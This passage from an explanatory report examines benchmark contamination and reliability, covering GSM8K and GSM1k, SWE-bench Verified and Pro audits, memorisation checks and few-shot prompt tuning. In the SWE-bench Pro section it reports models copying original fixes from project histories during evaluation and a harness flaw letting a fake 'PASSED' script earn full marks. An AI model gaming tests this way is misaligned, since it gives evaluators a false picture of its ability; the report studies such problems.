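If leaked questions caused the drops, the models that dropped most should also find the GSM8K test unusually easy to predict. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the average log-probability per character:

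(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the next piece of a test problem's text, p is the probability the model gives it based on all the text before it, and c is the number of characters. A higher value means the model predicted the text better, as it would if it had trained on that text.

The rank correlation between this measure and the drop was modest, at 0.36 (p = 0.03). The abstract labels this number r², which would imply a correlation of 0.6, but the paper's analysis gives it as the correlation itself. There were also clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but a fairly low log-probability. The Llemma models had high log-probabilities and almost no drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

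Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked questions are probably only part of the explanation. They suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems or picked the version of a model that scored best.

### How tuning raises a score

These routes differ in what happens when someone writes new questions:

| Route | What happens in development | Effect on a new, matched test |
|---|---|---|
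| Leaked questions | The model trains on the test questions or answers | The gain disappears |
| Similar questions | The model trains on many problems of the same type | Most of the gain remains |
| Question format | The model practises the layout, such as choosing a letter | The gain remains if the layout is the same |
| Choosing a checkpoint | The developer saves many versions and keeps the best scorer | The part due to luck disappears |
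| Real improvement | The model gets better at the skill | The gain remains, including on other kinds of test |

GSM1k can therefore expose leaked questions, but it would not detect most of the gain from practising similar problems, because that practice also raises GSM1k scores. That gain can be large. In *TinyGSM* (2023), researchers used GPT-3.5 to write problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions as short programs. Training on these problems raised the GSM8K test score of Phi-1.5, a small model, from 44.6% to 68.2%. Adding a verifier raised it to 81.5%.

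Very little extra training on text related to a benchmark can raise a model's score. HellaSwag tests common sense by asking a model to pick the most sensible continuation of a short text. Google trained Gemini Ultra for about a hundred more steps on web extracts that matched HellaSwag's training set, which it had kept out of the original training data. The score rose to 96.0%. Google's results table lists 87.8% for the model without those steps.

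These two scores are not strictly comparable, because the prompt included one solved example for the higher score and ten for the lower. That difference probably does not explain the rise, though, since GPT-4 scored lower with one example (92.3% in Google's test) than with ten (95.3% in OpenAI's). The extra steps were enough to change the order of the models. GPT-4 led by 7.5 points in Google's table, while Gemini Ultra led by 3.7 in the one-example comparison. Google published the less flattering figure and warned that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on what is in the training data.

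Picking the best-scoring checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) has a smaller effect if only luck is involved. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 80% on GSM8K-style problems. With 1,319 test questions, the standard error is 1.1 points, and the best of 20 independent scores would be about 2 points too high on average. The real excess would be smaller, because checkpoints from one training run tend to fail the same questions. This kind of luck cannot explain an 8-point drop. Picking checkpoints by test score also requires no leaked data, so *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated scoring on one held-out set as a separate way for test information to reach a model.

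### Giving every model the same practice

Since new questions cannot reveal this kind of practice, another approach is to give it to every model. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried this on 56 base models. They first compared models from before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe adding question-and-answer material to the first round of training. To allow for the fact that some models had far more computing power behind them, they fitted this equation:

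score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained all the models on the same practice material before testing them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead was no longer statistically significant. On GSM8K, the models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking of 56, and one moved 21 places.

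A further experiment tested how question format affected the newer models' lead. On HellaSwag and the science test ARC, they had no significant lead when scoring compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. A large lead appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, but it disappeared after all the models had trained on multiple-choice questions. Removing the letters from MMLU also removed the newer models' lead. The newer models had mostly become better at choosing a letter, and leaked questions would be a poor explanation for the results because the questions were the same in both formats.

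The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model both arithmetic reasoning and what the test looks like. If so, the newer models already had a real skill that the older ones gained only from the experiment's training. The comparison also holds computing power fixed, so it does not rule out that newer models were better overall. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note one practical gain: Llama 3 8B about matched Llama 2 70B, which took similar computing power to train but is much more expensive to run.

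### Is practising for the test legitimate?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider this practice cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers did not ban such training, and athletes came to see it as a good way to prepare. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) recommend giving every model the same practice as a default part of benchmarking.

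The defence is strongest when the task itself is useful. A customer who wants a model to solve arithmetic problems has no reason to object if it learned from 600,000 of them. Even some models that scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K had clearly learned something. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, close to the 54.4% of Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size.

It is much weaker for format. Few people need a model to choose between lettered options, so a gain that disappears without the letters is of little use to most people.

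It is harder to tell whether practice for one mathematics test improves mathematical ability in general. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that models ranked very differently on GSM8K and on MathQA, another mathematics test. After the models had equal practice, the two rankings agreed much better. This suggests that some of the original scores reflected familiarity with a particular test.

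Wang and Heckel train each model on a single solved example, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers. The model answers each question several times, and training rewards answers that agree with the majority. This avoids the need for a large practice set, which can be hard to find and can affect the result. When they gave one small model 1,000 practice problems, its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on where the problems came from. Because their method uses the test questions, they also tried training on half of MATH-500 and testing on the other half, and the scores were almost the same.

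Wang and Heckel used this to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points, though some of that lead may come from differences in set-up, because the scores came from separate papers. After practice, the lead almost disappeared. One family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept an advantage, which Wang and Heckel take as a sign of real improvement in reasoning. Its developers had trained it on the output of a much stronger model.

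Training a model on a useful task is legitimate, and people who use the released model benefit from it. But its score then shows only how well it solves problems like those in GSM8K after an unknown amount of practice, so the score is poor evidence that one developer has found a better way to build models.

### Fresh tests on current models

Most of the models in these comparisons are now old, and GSM1k is no longer a safe test for new ones, because Scale AI committed to publishing it by June 2025. Leaked GSM8K questions are still a problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, reports a direct check of four recent base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a test question as leaked if it was not in the prompt and the model wrote it out word for word with the right answer.

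Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test in this way. The other three models reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%. ERNIE scored 91.2%, which falls to 17.2% if every leaked question counts as wrong.

The lower figure does not estimate ERNIE's ability, since the model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. It is fairer to compare its accuracy on the leaked questions with its accuracy on the rest, which can be worked out from the published numbers. The 17.2 points all come from the 19.9% of questions that ERNIE did not reproduce, so it got about 86% of those right, against about 92% of the leaked ones. That 6-point gap is similar to the larger drops on GSM1k. It may understate the effect of the leak, because a model can have trained on a question without reproducing it.

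*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) avoids old questions by measuring how well base models predict newly published news, fiction, code and scientific papers. This makes leaks much less likely, but it does not test whether a model can solve a problem.

The closest recent equivalents of GSM1k for models that have finished training are in programming. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as a set of 113 software tasks that its makers wrote from scratch. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on an older test, SWE-Bench Pro, and 0% on DeepSWE. The article suggests that contamination may have inflated the older score. But nobody matched the two tests for difficulty, and the best model scored only 70% on DeepSWE, so harder tasks could also explain the lower score.

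A later test, MaxxBench, stays closer to the original questions. Its makers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updated the marking to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two current models. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks but 68.0% of the changed ones, a drop of 15.8 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%.

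With 89 tasks, the margin of error on each drop is roughly 9 points, even after accounting for the tasks being paired. Both drops are larger than that, and larger than any on GSM1k. Some of the difference could still come from the changed tasks being harder. Both models solved more than 60% of the changed tasks, so most of their ability carried over. But their original scores overstated how well they would do when a familiar task changed.

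## SWE-bench Verified: how a coding benchmark stopped being informative

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that became the standard measure of how well models write code. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had published the set, stopped reporting scores on it. It had found that many of the unsolved tasks had faulty tests, and that leading models had been trained on some of the solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation less than five months later because many of Pro's tasks were faulty too.

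### A bug report, a code change and hidden tests

Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Someone reported a problem in a post called an issue, and a programmer later fixed it and added tests. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and then edits the code.

The evaluation code grades the result by running two groups of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the original fix, and check that the model's change hasn't broken other features. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

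The original programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject other correct fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The issue reports that the library ignores a setting called `copy`. The hidden test requires a warning that the setting is out of date, in the exact words the programmers chose in a later discussion that the model can't see.

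OpenAI was using the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, to track whether its models were becoming risky. Because impossible tasks would make a model look less capable than it was, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers for each. It dropped a task if any of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks. OpenAI and the researchers who created SWE-bench chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

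GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. This suggests that the review had removed many impossible tasks.

### The slowdown and the audit

A year later the best score was 74.9%. Over the next six months it rose only to 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The two scores cover slightly different sets of tasks. OpenAI ran GPT-5, which scored 74.9%, on only 477 of the 500 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, while later Anthropic models ran on all 500. Depending on how GPT-5 would have done on the other 23, the real gain was between about 5 and 9.5 points. Even a gain of 9.5 points is a marked slowdown after a rise of more than 40 points in the previous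 year.

Either the models had stopped improving or few fair tasks were left to solve. To find out, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They judged that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
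|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for things the issue does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In a task from the code checker Pylint, for example, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. A task from the mathematics library SymPy has the second fault. The original change fixed three problems in one function and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

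The 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI reviewed only tasks that o3 had trouble with. The audit would also have missed most tests that are lenient enough to accept wrong solutions, since o3 would probably have passed them every time.

### How OpenAI checked for memorised fixes

OpenAI first suspected memorisation when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The solution to one of them, from the web framework Django, must include a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly require. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

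OpenAI then checked every task by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, original fix and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details of the task from the other model, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new detail about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not included too much of that detail themselves.

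All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. The published examples are not equally convincing, though:

- Gemini received only a task's ID. It produced the corrected rule for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change, which would be very hard to guess.
- GPT-5.2 reproduced a two-line fix, but the prompt had told it that the function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Much of the fix follows from that hint.
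- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. The original fix deleted those lines, so Opus had remembered the old code, which any model taking the test can read anyway.

The check shows that the models had trained on some of this material. OpenAI warned in 2024 that this was likely because the projects are public. But its 2026 report does not include how many tasks each model could reproduce or how many points this added to the scores. A model that recalls a fix after 15 turns of questioning may not recall it while working on the task.

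*BenchChecker* (2026) identified contaminated cases among the ten best entries on the Verified leaderboard. Excluding them lowered the entries' overall scores by up to 11.8%. The drop was more than 20% on tasks that should take a person one to four hours, and less than 10% on shorter ones. *BenchChecker* concludes that models rely more on memory when tasks are hard. However, Verified has only 45 tasks that should take more than an hour, so a 20% drop there is nine tasks at most.

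*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled the right file path up to 76% of the time for Verified tasks and up to 53% for other tasks. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) objects that reviewers had picked the Verified tasks for their clear descriptions, which could also make the right file easier to guess. Its own audit found many tasks open to contamination but fewer confirmed cases.

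### Scores above the ceiling

59.4% of the 138 tasks is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The 80.9% score from early 2026 is below that limit, but later models scored well above it. The scores below are averages over five runs, from the reports Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and with Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

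| Model | Score | Tasks passed | Fewest of the 82 faulty tasks it can have passed | Fewest of the 49 with narrow tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 469.5 | 51.5 | 18.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 475 | 57 | 24 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 477.5 | 59.5 | 26.5 |

The fourth column assumes that the model passed all 418 other tasks. The last column assumes that it also passed all the faulty tasks that don't have narrow tests, so the real numbers could be higher.

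Mythos Preview passed at least 51 faulty tasks on average, and luck can't explain much of this. A model might happen to choose the right function name in one run, but that would add only a fifth of a task to an average over five runs.

The audit may have been too strict. OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so a very good model might pass some of them. A thorough programmer might notice all three SymPy problems and fix them together. In 2024, three reviewers looked at each of these 82 tasks, and none found a serious fault. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%, which would limit scores to 90 to 95%, close to what the best models now achieve.

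The other likely explanation is that Mythos Preview memorised some fixes. Even if every wide test was passable, it must have passed 18 or 19 tasks with narrow tests. It could have inferred some of the required names from the surrounding code, but it may have memorised others. In early copies of SWE-bench, a model could also look up a fix it hadn't memorised, because the project's history included later versions of the code.

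Anthropic argues that memorisation does not explain its models' gains. It had a Claude model compare each solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the solution was memorised, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. It also checked for copied comments. At Anthropic's main setting, these checks excluded 8 to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, which left most of its 13.1-point lead on Verified intact.

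This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6. It does not establish how the model passed so many faulty tasks, because remembering a single function name can be enough to pass a narrow test, and a solution that shares only that name with the original would look independent. Anthropic also found a pattern in the flagged tasks that it considers consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder ones.

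Both explanations are probably partly right, but the published data can't show how much each contributes. This matters when people base larger claims on the score. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a LessWrong post, used Verified scores to estimate the length of task, in human working hours, that each model could complete half the time. The rise from 80.8% to 93.9% increased the estimate from 6 hours to 34.4. The commenter had never published the method because, without a known ceiling for the benchmark, the results "could really be anything".

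### SWE-bench Pro and its lower scores

Scale AI, which also made GSM1k, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). 731 tasks are public, 858 are held out, and 276 come from the private code of startups. The average fix changes 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need changes to only one or two lines. For the public tasks, the team chose projects whose licences make it legally risky for companies to train on the code.

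The best model in their results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6% of the public tasks. Pro also separated models that Verified could not:

| Model | Verified | Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |

The first three models tied on Verified, but their Pro scores range over 8 points. Some of that difference may be due to set-up, since the figures come from several reports.

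Clauday's blog post *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* attributes the gap between Opus 4.5's two scores to contamination: "Half the apparent skill was leakage." The scores don't show this, because Pro's tasks are also much harder than Verified's, whereas GSM1k's were not much harder than GSM8k's. Difficulty also complicates the comparison between Pro's public and private tasks. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public tasks and 15.7% on the private ones, but the startups' code used in the private tasks may be harder to work with. The 858 held-out tasks would allow a fairer check, since Scale AI built them to mirror the public set.

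OpenAI ran its memorisation check on SWE-bench Pro before recommending the benchmark. It found fewer and milder cases of memorisation than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

### Faults in the replacement

In May 2026 Datacurve, the company that makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's grading. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve took 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations on them three times, and had an AI judge assess the solutions. Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE.

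Marking errors on this scale also hide differences between models. If a model truly solves a share t of the tasks, its expected score is

score = 0.76 × t + 0.085 × (1 − t) = 0.085 + 0.675 × t

A model that solves 50% of the tasks would score about 42%, and one that solves 70% would score about 56%, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 13.5. A perfect model would score only 76%, less than Mythos 5 scored in June. The error rates are therefore rough, as expected from 30 tasks, and they may differ between models.

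OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers separately reviewed the same tasks. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

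The ceiling is about 75% rather than 70%, because some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, which raises scores. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the 75% figure leaves those out. Mythos 5 had already scored 80.3%, so some models were again passing tasks that reviewers considered unfair.

Some models had also found the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the team blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of them. The other 114 make up nearly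 16% of the public tasks.

### The repaired version

SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026, is Scale AI's attempt to repair the benchmark, together with the company Reflection AI. The team repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89:

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Marking software or computer environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 119 | 22 |
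| Tests miss part of the task | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

These 480 tasks are 66% of the original set, but this figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%. For 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to the marking files, such as limiting a test run to the relevant part of a project. When the engineers' review led to a change in a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. The new version also blocks internet access and marks each solution on a clean copy of the system. Under the old set-up, a program that fixed nothing could get full marks by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED".

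The repaired benchmark is already close to saturation. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1%, a difference of about two tasks. The set still separates them from weaker models such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which solves 87.2%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but the top two models are only three tasks apart.

The repair process may also have slightly favoured Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. To find faults, the team ran both models on every task and looked for reasonable solutions that the tests had rejected. It didn't do this for other models, so their reasonable but unusual solutions may still fail.

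Developers have not agreed on a replacement for Verified. Anthropic reported scores on both Verified and Pro in June 2026. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a developer's report from August, still uses Pro, modified to stop models from reading the solutions in the project history. Epoch AI labels Verified "Flawed" and now also tracks DeepSWE.

### Error audits of other benchmarks

Faulty questions also limit scores on tests with simple answers. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) checked a sample of MMLU questions by hand, using the original sources where possible, and released the sample with its errors labelled as MMLU-Redux. The share of faulty questions was large enough to matter, and attempts to correct them automatically did not work well. A wrong official answer penalises a model that answers correctly and rewards one that has memorised the answer key.

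Errors are even harder to find when few people can answer the questions. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the research-level problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Even so, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 revision corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. This makes sense if most of the errors were wrong answers in the key. Every model that solved such a problem lost the same mark, and since nearly all the problems are private, few models could have learned the wrong answer. The old scores were too low but still useful for comparing models. Faulty tests in SWE-bench are more likely to change the rankings, because the original fixes are public and a model that remembers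 one can pass a faulty test that a model better at programming fails.

### OpenAI's conflict of interest

OpenAI selected the Verified tasks, competed on them, and then announced that the scores no longer meant much. At the time, a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.5, held the record. OpenAI's second announcement, about SWE-bench Pro, also came after a rival reported a higher score. In June 2026, Anthropic reported 80.3% on Pro for Mythos 5 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI retracted its recommendation of Pro on July 8, the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

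Its findings about faulty tasks are still credible. OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, criticised its own earlier review, and reported contamination in its own model. Other companies with different interests also found serious faults in Pro. Datacurve had a rival benchmark to promote, but Scale AI had good reason to defend Pro and still changed or removed two-thirds of its public tasks.

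The Verified audit is weaker in its choice of tasks, because OpenAI reviewed only those that its own o3 model had trouble with. The audit would have missed a faulty test that accepted o3's solutions but rejected correct ones from Claude or Gemini.

OpenAI also claimed more than its evidence supported when it wrote that gains on Verified "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real programming ability. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, scores rose by 13 points on Verified, 24 on SWE-bench Pro and about 17 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Contamination may have inflated some of these gains, but Mythos Preview was very probably better at programming.

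## GPT-3 and the examples in the prompt: what few-shot and zero-shot claims leave out

"5-shot" and "zero-shot" refer only to the number of solved examples in the prompt. They leave out the labelled questions that researchers used to choose the prompt, and any practice at the task that the model had in training. The labels can therefore suggest that a model picked up a task from five examples, or needed none, when it may have had more help.

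### Three scores for GPT-3

In 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model to perform a task, which means training it further on thousands of solved examples. Brown and colleagues asked whether a large enough model could perform the task with just a few examples in its prompt instead. They tested GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100.

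| Benchmark | Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| WebQuestions | Factual questions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| LAMBADA | Giving the last word of a passage | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat a fine-tuned model, Google's T5-11B, by 14 points without any examples. (The three TriviaQA scores are not quite like for like, because the few-shot score comes from the official test and the other two from a separate development set.)

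On WebQuestions, the examples nearly tripled the score. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text, and that the model adapted to them. On LAMBADA, the answer is always a single word that ends the passage, but the passage alone doesn't indicate this to a model that simply continues text. Several examples make the format clear, though one is apparently not enough. The prompts with examples also used a fill-in-the-blank layout that the zero-shot prompt lacked, so the examples alone may not explain the 10-point gain.

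The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as models grew. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models may be better at learning from a prompt. They left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. The WebQuestions result looks more like recognition. Solved examples of other questions do not supply the answer to the next one, so GPT-3 must have learned most of those facts in training, and the examples must have helped it give them in the expected form.

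### The labelled questions behind a prompt

GPT-3 usually scored higher with more examples in the prompt, but not always. So where a benchmark had a development set, Brown and colleagues tried a few different numbers of examples on it and used the best one on the test set, as they openly reported. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) object that someone with only a handful of labelled examples could not have done this. They call the usual practice "tuned" few-shot learning. In "true" few-shot learning, the examples in the prompt are the only labelled data anyone uses, even for choosing the prompt.

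Suppose a team writes 20 prompts with the same five solved examples but different wording. It tries them all on 200 labelled questions and reports the best result as its "5-shot" score. Suppose also that the prompts' true accuracies average 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

1. A score of 70% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(5² + 3.2²) ≈ 6 points.
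2. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt therefore scores about 70 + 1.87 × 6 ≈ 81%.
3. Only about 70% of the variation between the measured scores is real (5² out of 6²), so only about 8 of the 11 points are real. The winning prompt's true accuracy is about 78%.

The other 3 points are luck and would disappear on new questions. If the team runs the winning prompt on a fresh test, as Brown and colleagues did where they could, it gets an unbiased score of 78%. But the team needed 205 labelled questions to find that prompt. A user with only the five examples would have to pick a prompt almost at random, and would get 70% on average.

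Could the five examples be enough to pick a good prompt? Perez and colleagues tested two methods that use nothing else. In cross-validation, the model sees four of the examples and predicts the answer to the fifth, and each example takes a turn as the fifth. The other method follows the minimum description length principle, which favours the prompt that best compresses the answers. Here the model predicts each example's answer after seeing only the examples before it. For a question xᵢ with answer yᵢ, the two measures are

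cross-validation = average of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other examples)

description length = average of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, examples 1 to i − 1)

where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Lower is better in both cases. The researchers averaged each measure over all 120 possible orders of the five examples.

The study used nine models, from a relative of GPT-2 with 82 million weights to the full GPT-3. The main test was LAMA, in which a model has to supply facts such as a person's birthplace. LAMA has 41 tasks, one for each kind of fact, with about 12 candidate prompts per task.

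On average, both methods chose prompts that scored 5 to 7 points lower than the best prompts, which were identified using a larger set of labelled questions. They did better than picking at random, but closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. With the full GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice. Using more computation or more examples, up to 40, did not consistently help. The results were similar on three classification tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

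Part of the 5-to-7-point gap is probably luck, as in the example above, because Perez and colleagues seem to have identified each best LAMA prompt by its score on the same 120 or so questions they used to measure it. Luck is less likely to explain how often the two methods chose a bad prompt. For most of the models, a prompt chosen by cross-validation had only about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt.

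Labelled examples left out of the few-shot count can also change a ranking. ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a model on 32 examples, led the few-shot results on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, with an average of 77.3. When Perez and colleagues chose two of its training settings using only the 32 examples, the average fell to between 73.0 and 73.4. Two earlier methods had published averages of 74.1 and 76.8, so ADAPET's lead depended on the extra labelled data used to choose those settings.

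Perez and colleagues recommend counting every labelled example that influenced any decision and listing all the prompts a team tried, though they admit these rules are strict. Tuned prompts also have a good defence, since a developer can search for one once and publish it for everyone to use. The score then fairly measures what the model can do with a good prompt, but it doesn't show how much a model can learn from five examples, the ability that made people interested in few-shot learning.

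### Which examples, in which order, and how many

The choice of prompt mattered for early models because reasonable prompts could give very different scores. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others as positive or negative. They tried ten sets of four reviews in all 24 possible orders. Reordering the reviews could change the accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%.

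The model tended to repeat answers that were common in the prompt or came near its end. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. Adding an example can therefore lower a score. On DBPedia, which asks for the topic of a text, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the example's topic.

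To reduce this bias without extra labels, Zhao and colleagues first replaced the review with "N/A". A neutral model would give "positive" and "negative" 50% each, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. They then divided each answer's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A". A review that first gets 60% positive and 40% negative now scores 0.60 / 0.618 ≈ 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 ≈ 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. The method improved average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

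An order of examples that works well for one model can work badly for another. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found an order that gave 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next largest. The rankings of the 24 orders for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. Giving two models the same few-shot prompt can therefore favour one of them by accident. *Order Matters* (2025) also reports that it is hard to find an order that works well everywhere.

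Lu and colleagues found a way to choose an order for the examples in the prompt without extra labels. The model generates test sentences, and the researchers keep the orders that lead it to use all the possible answers about equally often. This raised the largest GPT-2's average on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%. The method partly answers Perez and colleagues, but it suits only tasks with a short list of answers that are all fairly common.

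Larger models' accuracy varied less across prompts on some tasks. On film reviews, the full GPT-3's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points across prompts, compared with 10.7 for the small version. On Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, the full model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points. Prompts also affected later open models. On parts of MMLU, reordering the same five examples changed the scores of small base models by up to 3 points. A label such as "5-shot" doesn't specify the examples or their order, so readers can't correct for these effects.

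There was also no standard number of examples. Somani (2024) lists the usual counts in developers' reports as five for MMLU, eight for the multilingual arithmetic test MGSM, eleven for GSM8K, four for MATH, three for the reading test DROP and none for HumanEval. Developers had mostly copied these conventions from earlier reports. Somani's tests suggested that large models needed at most two examples, while smaller ones still benefited from more.

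### Zero examples in the prompt, many in training

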